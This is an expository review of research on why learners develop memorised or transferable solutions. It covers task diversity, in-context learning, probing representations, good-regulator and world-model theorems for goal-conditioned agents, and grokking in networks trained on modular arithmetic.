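# When changing tasks and goals lead learning systems to transferable representations

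## Memorised and transferable solutions

In psychology and machine learning, *transfer* is the effect that learning some tasks has on how well a learner performs other tasks or how quickly it learns them. The amount of transfer depends on what the learner took from the earlier tasks. Suppose two children get full marks on a list of sums, one by adding and the other by having memorised the answers. A sum that isn't on the list would show which child can add. Researchers have studied the same difference in artificial neural networks, simulated evolution and people, and have asked what leads a learner to a solution that transfers. Much of this work examines whether a learner whose tasks or goals vary is more likely to develop a general solution than one that practises a single task.

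A *memorising solution* stores the answers to the examples or tasks seen in training, so it works only for those. A *generalising solution* captures what the examples or tasks share, so it also works on unseen ones.

### What a low training error leaves open

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would make that error (also called the loss) larger or smaller. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next example. In *reinforcement learning*, there are no correct answers to compare with. The network picks actions, and the program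 adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more frequent. Both methods adjust the weights based only on error or reward, so the trained weights may encode a rule or a list of answers.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary networks can memorise a whole training set. The networks were trained on images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, with labels assigned at random, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". They still reached zero loss on the training set. Because no rule links these pictures to their labels, the networks can only have stored the examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares this result with training on the true labels in a small table. The same networks have low training error in both cases, but their error on new images is low after training on true labels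 and high after training on random ones.

Ranking networks by training loss can put the best generaliser last. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies networks that learn in context, meaning that they solve a new task from examples in the input without changing their weights. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks' training loss rose and their loss on test tasks fell.

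### Tasks, representations and kinds of novelty

A *task* is a problem with its own correct answers or its own reward. The *objective*, or *goal*, is whatever determines the learner's score. *Task diversity* is the number and variety of distinct tasks in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple setting that illustrates these terms. An urn holds balls of, say, eight types in some proportion. The network receives a sequence of draws from one urn and must predict the next ball. Each urn is a task, and the number of urns in the training pool is the task diversity.

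A *representation* is the internal form in which a learner encodes its inputs and what it knows about them. In a network, this is the pattern of activity in the layers between input and output. Representations matter for transfer because those learned on earlier tasks can often be reused for a new one. For example, a network that already encodes the position of every piece on a board has little left to learn in order to tell which side has more pieces.

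*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks, as when knowing Spanish speeds up learning Italian. *Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, such as the effect of Italian lessons on the learner's Spanish. If the Spanish gets worse, the backward transfer is negative, which is called *forgetting*.

A learner can meet a new input to a known task, a new task in a known environment, or a new environment, and claims about generalisation often conflate these. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were close to perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect) on solar systems outside the training set, which were new inputs to a known task.

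Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a new task in the same environment. They trained it a little further on a small sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula to describe the predicted forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A comparison learner that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly did recover the law, so a learner with the right representation could find it. A new environment would have been an even harder test, for instance a universe in which gravity weakened with distance at a different rate.

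Vafa and colleagues describe this as a failure to acquire a *world model*, meaning information that a system can use to predict the consequences of actions in an environment. The narrower conclusion that matters here is that a system can perform almost perfectly on new inputs and still transfer almost nothing to a new task.

### When a rule costs less than a store

One reason a learner might build a general solution is that it can take less storage than memorising many separate ones. In an invented example, storing the solution to one task takes 8 numbers, and storing a rule that solves every task of that kind takes 400. Memorising ten solutions takes 80 numbers, far fewer than the rule. At 50 tasks the two take equal storage, and beyond that the rule takes less. For a thousand tasks, memorising takes 8,000 numbers and the rule still takes 400.

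The urns have the same structure. A memorising predictor keeps a table of the eight proportions in every training urn and predicts from the urns that fit the draws so far. A generalising predictor counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count, and scales the results so that they sum to one. Only the table grows with the number of training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and any table it needs, then taking the size of the smallest file.

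In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply the argument within a single task, where the things to store are examples. A memorised solution has to change with nearly every added example but a rule does not, so they expect the two to be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

The arithmetic compares only finished solutions, so it leaves out a good deal, including how training reaches them. Training moves the weights in small steps from a random start, so a compact rule is no use if those steps do not lead to it, or lead to memorised solutions much sooner. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a small model in which the number of tasks at which the network switches to generalising depends on how fast its memorising and generalising parts learn relative to each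 other, though the paper notes that capacity limits may matter elsewhere.

Whether memorising is easier to learn at first depends on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) measures the difficulty of learning by the total error that builds up over 50,000 training steps. In recognising handwritten characters, networks built up less error when learning to get the answer from examples in the input than when learning to store it in their weights. The opposite was true for predicting points on a sine wave, because a single wave requires storing very little.

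The example is also silent on how long the learner practises each task, and this turns out to matter a lot. On the training tasks the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss, because it bets on exactly the urns that occur there. That advantage keeps accumulating as training goes on, while the cost of the larger table stays the same. Wurgaft and colleagues write the balance as

log-odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

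where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is, ΔK is how much more complex it is (weighted by the network's preference for simple solutions), and γ and α are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. Early on ΔK dominates and the rule wins. Later the first term can overtake it. With a middling number of tasks their networks did behave like the counting rule for a while and then drifted towards the table. In networks with wider layers the weight on complexity was smaller, and memorising took over more readily.

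So the break-even point rises with practice and with the size of the network, rather than staying at 50. It may also disappear. With enough urns, the table and the rule predict almost the same thing, so ΔL shrinks towards zero, and if the formula still holds there, the takeover never happens. The economy argument seems credible about the direction of task diversity's effect, but much less so for calculating where the switch will happen.

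### What changes, and what comes back

Experiments on these questions differ in how much the task changes while the learner is learning.

- With one fixed task, only the examples vary. The choice is between storing them and finding the rule behind them.
- With many tasks at once, training draws on a pool and mixes the tasks together, so that the learner keeps returning to each of them.
- With a new task in every episode (an episode is one short run of interaction, after which the situation resets), a stored answer is out of date almost at once. What carries over is a way of finding answers. Training over many tasks so that the learner becomes better at learning new ones is called *meta-learning*.
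- Goals can switch and return: the learner works towards one, then another, then the first again.
- In a long sequence of new tasks, each gets its turn and gives way to the next, and forgetting becomes a problem as well as transfer.

Every move to a different task is a *distribution shift*, a change in the mix of inputs or tasks that the learner encounters. Both the amount of shift and what returns afterwards matter, especially whether whole tasks return or only parts of them.

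Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) set up both cases in *Been There, Done That*. Their learner faced a row of ten slot machines, one of which paid out with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, and it had ten pulls to find and use the good one. Each arrangement was identified by a barcode, and ten arrangements came up ten times each in random order. Because whole tasks return, the best strategy when one does is to look up the old answer. The researchers gave the learner a memory that saved its internal state under the barcode and restored it when a similar code appeared. The learner earned much more with this memory than without it. In a version with handwritten characters in place of barcodes, its losses shrank with each repeat even though the weights were frozen.

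Another experiment used two machines, each with its own symbol. A symbol always meant the same chance of a payout, but it reappeared with different partners and in different positions. Storing the answer "choose the left one" was therefore useless, while knowing a symbol's value helped in every combination. Repeating parts of a task can thus favour reusable knowledge, whereas repeating a whole task favours looking up a stored answer. Repeating parts may also favour a system that handles each part with separate machinery and so has high *modularity*, meaning dense connections within the system's parts and sparse ones between them.

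Ritter's learner shows that a system can need both memorised and transferable solutions. Its memory held specific answers. Its weights held a general method for exploring unfamiliar machines, because the experimenters kept reshuffling which code went with which machine.

### How to tell which solution a learner has

The most direct evidence comes from *held-out tasks*, which are used only for testing and never for training. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their networks on sequences from 500 such tasks. A network that has only memorised its training tasks fails this test if the new tasks are far enough from the stored ones. But if the pool of training tasks is dense, a memoriser with thousands of urns will have one close to almost any new urn and will pass. Held-out tasks also usually come from the same family as the training tasks. The orbit network, for example, would have passed any number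 of tests on unseen solar systems, but passing such tests is evidence only about that family of tasks.

A second approach is to give the learner a few examples of a new task and watch how quickly or sensibly it picks the task up, compared with an untrained network of the same design. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then fitted each one to small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. They checked whether each network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On this check, a recurrent network, an older design, scored 0.632 after training on Othello and 0.228 without it. A transformer, the design behind current language models, scored 0.703 with the training and 0.708 without. Its score for separating different boards was 0.624 with the training and 0.843 without. This suggests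 that training on Othello did not help the transformer use the board in new tasks, although its preferred move was legal about nine times in ten.

Fast learning can also be misleading. Ritter's learner did well within a few pulls on a familiar barcode because it remembered the task. An observer who did not know the task had occurred before would have thought it was remarkably good at learning.

The remaining evidence comes from the network's internal activity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the *linear probe*, a linear predictor fitted to this activity to test what can be read from it. If a probe can recover the board from the activity of a game-playing network, that suggests but does not prove that the network has learned to represent the board.

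That conclusion needs more support than it usually gets. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights, and recommends comparing every probe result with such a baseline. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, found that probes easily predicted the chemical properties of molecules from their trained network, but did about as well with an untrained copy. The difference was no more than 0.005 even for drug-likeness, which the training had rewarded.

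*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that with enough random features, a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity. In the paper's simulation, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for near-perfect recovery of two hidden coordinates. The paper suggests the reverse test of measuring how much of the network's activity the coordinates account for. They accounted for about 20% in the random network and 99% in a network trained to report the coordinates with a penalty on large weights.

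Probes can also miss structure that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did, so a poor result from a linear probe does not show that the structure is missing. Even information that a model learned in training may go unused. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that the proper way to test whether the model uses it is to change the activity along the direction that the probe found and see whether the output changes as it should.

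A more basic problem is that a network's behaviour may reveal little about its representations, and vice versa. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every possible solution for a network with two linear layers. Because the second layer can undo what the first does, nearly any activity between them can produce the same outputs. One network in the paper places items correctly in a hierarchy even though its internal activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. This freedom remains even when the network has low error on new examples, but requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts it and pushes the network towards representations that reflect the task.

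## What theorems say about agents that must serve many goals

A network with a single task can encode its inputs in almost any way and still give the right outputs. But theorists in control theory, causal inference and reinforcement learning have tried to prove that a system that does well enough at enough different goals must have a model of its environment. They mean quite different things by "model", so their proofs support different conclusions.

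### The good regulator theorem

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A *regulator* is anything that holds an outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain, to the extent that it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

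Their proof concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Regulation is successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary. If a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes, it isn't the best possible, because always giving the response with the more common outcome would make the outcomes vary less. In the best regulator, all the responses that occur in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome. The simplest of the best regulators gives only one response in each state, so its response is a function of the state, R = h(S).

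The proof shows nothing more about h, which can be any function, including one that gives the same response in every state. For example, if a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather as long as its heater is off, the best regulator is a heater that never comes on. Its response is a constant function of the weather, so by this definition it is a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby also note that some equally successful regulators are not models even in their sense, and describe these as unnecessarily complex.

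Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S. A device that merely copied S to its output could therefore count as a model without inferring anything.

### Keeping information for a game not yet chosen

Wentworth starts the repair by letting the regulator see only some data X about the system. The simplest of the best regulators then behaves as if it computed the *posterior*, the probability of each possible system state given the data, and chose its response from that alone. This still describes only the regulator's behaviour, because a device that went straight from data to response without representing a posterior could behave identically.

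To draw conclusions about the regulator's internal structure, Wentworth splits its decision into two stages. The regulator first receives data X and keeps only a summary, M. It then receives more data, Y, which determines its task. Wentworth calls each possible task a "game". The regulator must choose R from M and Y, without going back to X. M must be as small as possible while still allowing the best choice in every game.

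An invented example shows why this forces M to carry so much information. A forecaster looks at the sky (X) at dawn and leaves a note (M) for a colleague who hasn't seen the sky. In the afternoon, someone offers the colleague a ticket, at price Y, that pays £1 if it rains that evening. The colleague should buy it whenever the probability of rain is higher than the price in pounds.

If the price is always 50p, the note only needs to say "buy" or "don't buy", so the same note works whether the sky makes rain 60% or 90% likely. If the price may also be 75p, those two skies need different notes. If any price can come up, the note has to give the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities there is a price between them at which the colleague should buy in one case and refuse in the other.

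The general argument has the same form. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the best play is the same in every game, so a minimal summary won't distinguish them. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy.) If they give different posteriors, a rich enough set of games contains at least one in which the best play differs, so the summary must distinguish them. M therefore takes exactly one value for each posterior. The regulator can use any encoding, but it must store the posterior and nothing else.

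The result needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility (the average value of the results).
- Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the earlier stage until it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, so the regulator keeps the least that still allows the best decisions.
- Whenever two posteriors differ, some value of Y selects a game in which the best play differs too.

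The condition that limits how much information is kept is another form of the argument that rules are better than stored answers because they take up less space. Without this condition, the forecaster could leave a photograph of the sky, and a learner with enough memory could keep its raw data.

The variety of goals enters through the condition about games, which concerns what the goals depend on more than how many there are. A thousand afternoons of 50p tickets would require no more information in the note than one afternoon. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, treats these results as close to trivial and makes the related objection that a regulator can manage with a model of its utility and no model of the environment as a whole. With one fixed reward, for instance, it only needs to know how much reward to expect from each state. This seems right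 for a single goal. With many games, though, the regulator has to know the expected utility of its options in all of them, and if the games are rich enough, that information fixes the posterior, just as knowing whether to buy a ticket at every price fixes the chance of rain.

### Recovering an environment from an agent's choices

The conditions of perfect play and penalized memory use are hard to check in a real learner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops both conditions and considers agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed *transition probability* P. The agent can see its current state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with bounded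 error.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Larger goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives, of which the agent needs to achieve only one. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

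A *goal-conditioned agent* takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 90% of the best agent's. If the best agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 45% of the time.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

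|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at n = 2, 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. The limit at n = 2 is uninformative, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. At large depths, the limit can be low even for an agent that often fails. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the limit at n = 500 is still 0.10.

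The theorem guarantees little about rare transitions. For P = 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the limit is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent's choices need not reflect that the transition can happen.

The estimates come from either-or goals. Suppose action a in state s leads to s′ with probability 0.3, and a researcher who doesn't know this wants to learn it from the agent. The researcher offers the agent two alternatives, both of which require it to go to s ten times and take action a each time. The agent achieves the first if it lands in s′ at most r times, and the second if it lands there more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them.

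At r = 2, "more than 2" has a probability of 0.62 and "at most 2" has 0.38, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". At r = 3, "at most 3" has a probability of 0.65, so the agent switches, and the researcher estimates P as 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative whenever it is at least half as likely as the other, which is the case at both r = 2 and r = 3. It may therefore switch at r = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4. More trials give a finer estimate but make the goal deeper.

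Varying r serves the same purpose as varying the price of the rain ticket. No single goal depends on the exact probability, but only an agent whose choices fit the probability can do well at all of them. The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small subset of n either-or goals, not at every goal of depth n.

Variety alone isn't enough if the goals are all short. Theorem 2 shows this for agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, no procedure can extract anything about the transition probabilities from its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions). The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal, so it would pick the same action whether two actions' chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

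Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Even with the longest records, the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 4%. This is good evidence that the theorem's worst-case condition is stricter than it needs to be, at least in a small environment where the agent can see everything. However, the errors on particular transitions could still be large even when the average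 is low.

### New goals and new environments

All of this concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, study the opposite case, where the objective is fixed and the environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of variables that cause one another. A change to the environment is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a value or alters it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. They also allow mixtures, in which an intervention happens only some of the time.

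A program has to guess whether it is raining from whether the road is wet. Rain causes wet roads, not the reverse. If a cleaning lorry starts hosing down the road every morning, a wet road stops being evidence of rain, but if the season turns wetter, it becomes stronger evidence. If the program adjusts its guesses correctly to both changes, its behaviour fits only that direction of cause.

Richens and Everitt show that this holds for almost all environments in their class. In these environments, the best decisions under every mixture of interventions determine the full causal network of everything that influences the objective, including its probabilities. They recover the network by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. If it rains on 40% of days and only rain or the lorry can wet the road, then "rain" stops being the best guess for a wet road once the lorry comes on more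 than two-thirds of days. Someone who knew only that the program switched its guess at two-thirds could calculate the 40%.

If an agent is slightly worse than perfect, the causal model recovered from it is only approximate. The model may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall as long as the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for these changes.

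Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals. To pursue any goal about rain and roads in a fixed climate, an agent that plans journeys needs to know only how often each combination of rain and wet road follows each of its actions. Those frequencies fit "rain wets the road" and "wet roads bring rain" equally well. The agent needs to know which is true only when something like the lorry changes the environment. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge new goals require, because transition probabilities already describe the effects of the agent's own actions.

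If this is right, a learner trained on many goals in one environment does not need to learn which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It may transfer well to every new goal and still fail when the environment changes.

The causal theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must make good decisions under every mixture of interventions, and it must be told which change took place. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the environment, which include most of what a robot does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove that last restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

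### Agents that fail, randomise or cannot see

The complete failures in the 20-state experiment were to be expected. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent following a deterministic rule based only on the goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level as depth grows without limit. For example, an agent that completes a step 99% as often as the best agent will succeed less than 1% as often on a goal that repeats the step 500 times. So although the 2025 formula gives an arbitrarily accurate model from any agent with δ below 1, given enough depth, most agents can't meet that condition at those depths.

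Lu and colleagues respond by looking at one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone, and they require a δ below 0.5 only on those. Their limit on the error is

(1/(2(n+1)) + δP(1−P)) / (1−2δ)

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the new limit is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the earlier formula. It stays lower only until n is a little over 500, because it never falls below 0.03 for these values of P and δ.

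A serious limitation is that someone must already know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, to establish which transitions qualify. Lu and colleagues also show that this outside check can't be dropped, because when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The method is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but much less useful for discovering what an agent knows about a world that nobody has measured.

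In a maze of 625 cells, the agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door by a near-optimal route when both were placed at transitions that had passed the check. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. These results support the check, but the agent planned its routes on a map built from random walks, so they don't show whether a learner without a built-in map would form one.

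*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise. Their δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The limit on the error of the estimates is also higher. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, at a depth of about 500, it is 0.05, up from 0.03.

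Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The agent can be given a choice between landing in s′ a set number of times in a row and missing it a set number of times in a row. If the probability P of landing in s′ is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three misses (probability 0.34) to one hit (0.30), but prefers one hit to four misses (0.24). These two choices are enough to show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

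The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully see their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. Such an agent might achieve a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes explains that the goals set no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually get to s and take action a as often as it needs to. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing which alternative is more likely. The result also depends on defining goals by the true states. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would need to know nothing about the transitions. The theorem might also fail if there were a penalty for slowness.

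This makes the partial-observation result less impressive than it sounds. The result shows that the either-or goals are an efficient way to ask about a probability, but not that an agent has to understand a world it can't see in order to act well there.

### A model in the policy and a model in the agent

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model of its environment, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A policy could therefore contain a model even if the agent had only memorised what to do. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent could store the right first move for 50 either-or goals about each probability, 100,000 moves in all, together with a route to every state. It would do perfectly on those goals, and a researcher could recover the environment from its choices,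 but it would have no basis for choosing a move on a goal outside its table.

A table of the 2,000 probabilities would be far smaller and, combined with a planning method, would work for any goal in that environment. The 2025 theorem gives no reason to prefer the smaller table, though, because it includes no penalty for using memory. Wentworth's argument includes such a penalty, which is why it reaches a conclusion about what the regulator stores. Even the smaller table records only how one environment behaves. Some trained networks, such as the one trained on simulated orbits, predict very well without learning anything they can reuse elsewhere.

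The recovery procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its choices would poorly reflect what it knows. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that probing the agent's internal activity might succeed where their procedure fails.

The theorems all start with an agent that already does well at the relevant goals and derive what must be true of it, so they don't show whether training on many goals will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that it could, because a learner would need an implicit model to do well across varied training tasks, and that model could then support tasks the learner had never met. The proof supports the first claim for any learner that reaches a low failure rate on suitable goals. The second claim requires a learner that can use its model, which the agent with 100,000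 stored moves cannot do.

Research on artificial life has also produced many simple agents that regulate without any apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile these agents with the old claim by changing what it means to have a model. They define a set of good combined states of agent and environment, and a smaller set within it that the two never leave after entering. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the smaller set. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives input. Every good regulator therefore has a model, in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

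The model may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective's beliefs depend heavily on what witnesses have said and which suspects have been ruled out. The theorem covers both, but Virgo and colleagues see no reason to take the interpretation seriously for the doorstop. Their result assumes a fixed good set, and when the goal is fixed, the environment can largely achieve it without the agent's help. A device that had to hold the door open for some visitors and shut it against others would need internal states that varied with who was coming.

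## One fixed task: how networks move from memorising to a rule

A network trained on one fixed task sometimes learns a general rule, even though a fixed goal doesn't force a learner to model anything. In the best-studied cases, researchers train a network on some entries of a small arithmetic table and test it on the others.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on tables such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, on which 0 comes after 96. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 on this clock. The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. Each number was a separate symbol with no indication of its size, so the network could learn about 49 only from the equations that contained it.

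The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised to the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and it neared perfect accuracy there only around step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large share, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rises more or less together. When networks trained on 25–30% of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of data increased the time they took to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points multiplies the training time by five to eight. On some tables, the networks didn't generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network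 didn't generalise within its 100,000 steps even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. They analysed its weights and found that it had learned a rule for adding numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle.

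A 12-hour clock shows how this works. The hour hand moves 30° per hour, so to add 8 and 7, it starts at 12 and turns 240°, then another 210°. The total is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which leaves the hand pointing at 3.

The network doesn't add angles directly. It encodes each number by how far up and how far right the tip of the hand is, which are the cosine and sine of the angle, and it combines two numbers by multiplying these positions:

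cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

The hand's tip is level with the centre and as far right as it can go, so the answer is 3. The output layer then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the hand. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

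On a single clock with 113 numbers, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours, 1 against 0.998. The network used five clocks, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as that one. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased its loss, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions of activity that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. These interventions provide much stronger evidence than a successful linear probe.

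They then repeated the deletions on versions of the network saved during training, and found that the rule had developed long before test loss dropped. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the rotations to solve the training sums, but the stored answers still interfered with its answers to new ones. The sudden drop in test loss seen in grokking came only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, because the stored answers were fading.

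Later work suggests that networks don't all learn the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which other training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums. Simple networks without a transformer's attention layers used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers, far more than transformers did.

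### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading of the stored answers to *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The network then minimises

total loss = error + α · ½ · (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues explain how this can favour a rule over a store even when both get every training example right. A network gives each possible answer a score, and it can keep reducing its error by raising the right answer's score further above the rest. That takes larger weights, which the penalty opposes. They call a circuit (a mechanism inside the network) *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights.

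Suppose a store and a rule both put the right answer 10 points ahead, but the squared weights sum to 100 for the store and 60 for the rule. Their error is the same, but the rule's total loss is 20α lower. Training can therefore keep reducing the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the store long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* argues that grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and is slower to learn. In a small simulation that varied these properties, test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient, and fell straight away when it was as quick to learn as the memorising one. So efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using, and the difference in learning speed delays generalisation.

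Which solution is more efficient also depends on the amount of data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and found that larger training sets required larger weights to reach the same scores. For networks that had learned the rotation rule, the size of the training set made no difference. Memorising therefore requires smaller weights than the rule when the training set is below some *critical dataset size*.

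This led them to predict that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero. They called this *ungrokking*. The change was sharp and came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted.

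Ungrokking is an unusual kind of forgetting because the network doesn't have to learn anything new, only stop seeing some of the old examples. A learner may therefore need to keep seeing a wide enough variety of examples to retain a general rule it has already learned.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. That is a small share of the networks, but the theory allowed for this outcome without strictly requiring it.

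### Whether the delay needs weight decay

Power and colleagues report in an appendix that their million-step run used no weight decay. In their other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other methods. Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure during training towards simpler solutions). Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay. They suspect that training by small steps has a bias similar to that of weight decay.

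*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of the failures to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its error just by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change any answer. To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each score and adds up the results. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a wrong answer 16 points behind the right one adds too little to change the sum. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed error is exactly zero, and the right answer's score no longer produces any adjustment to the weights.

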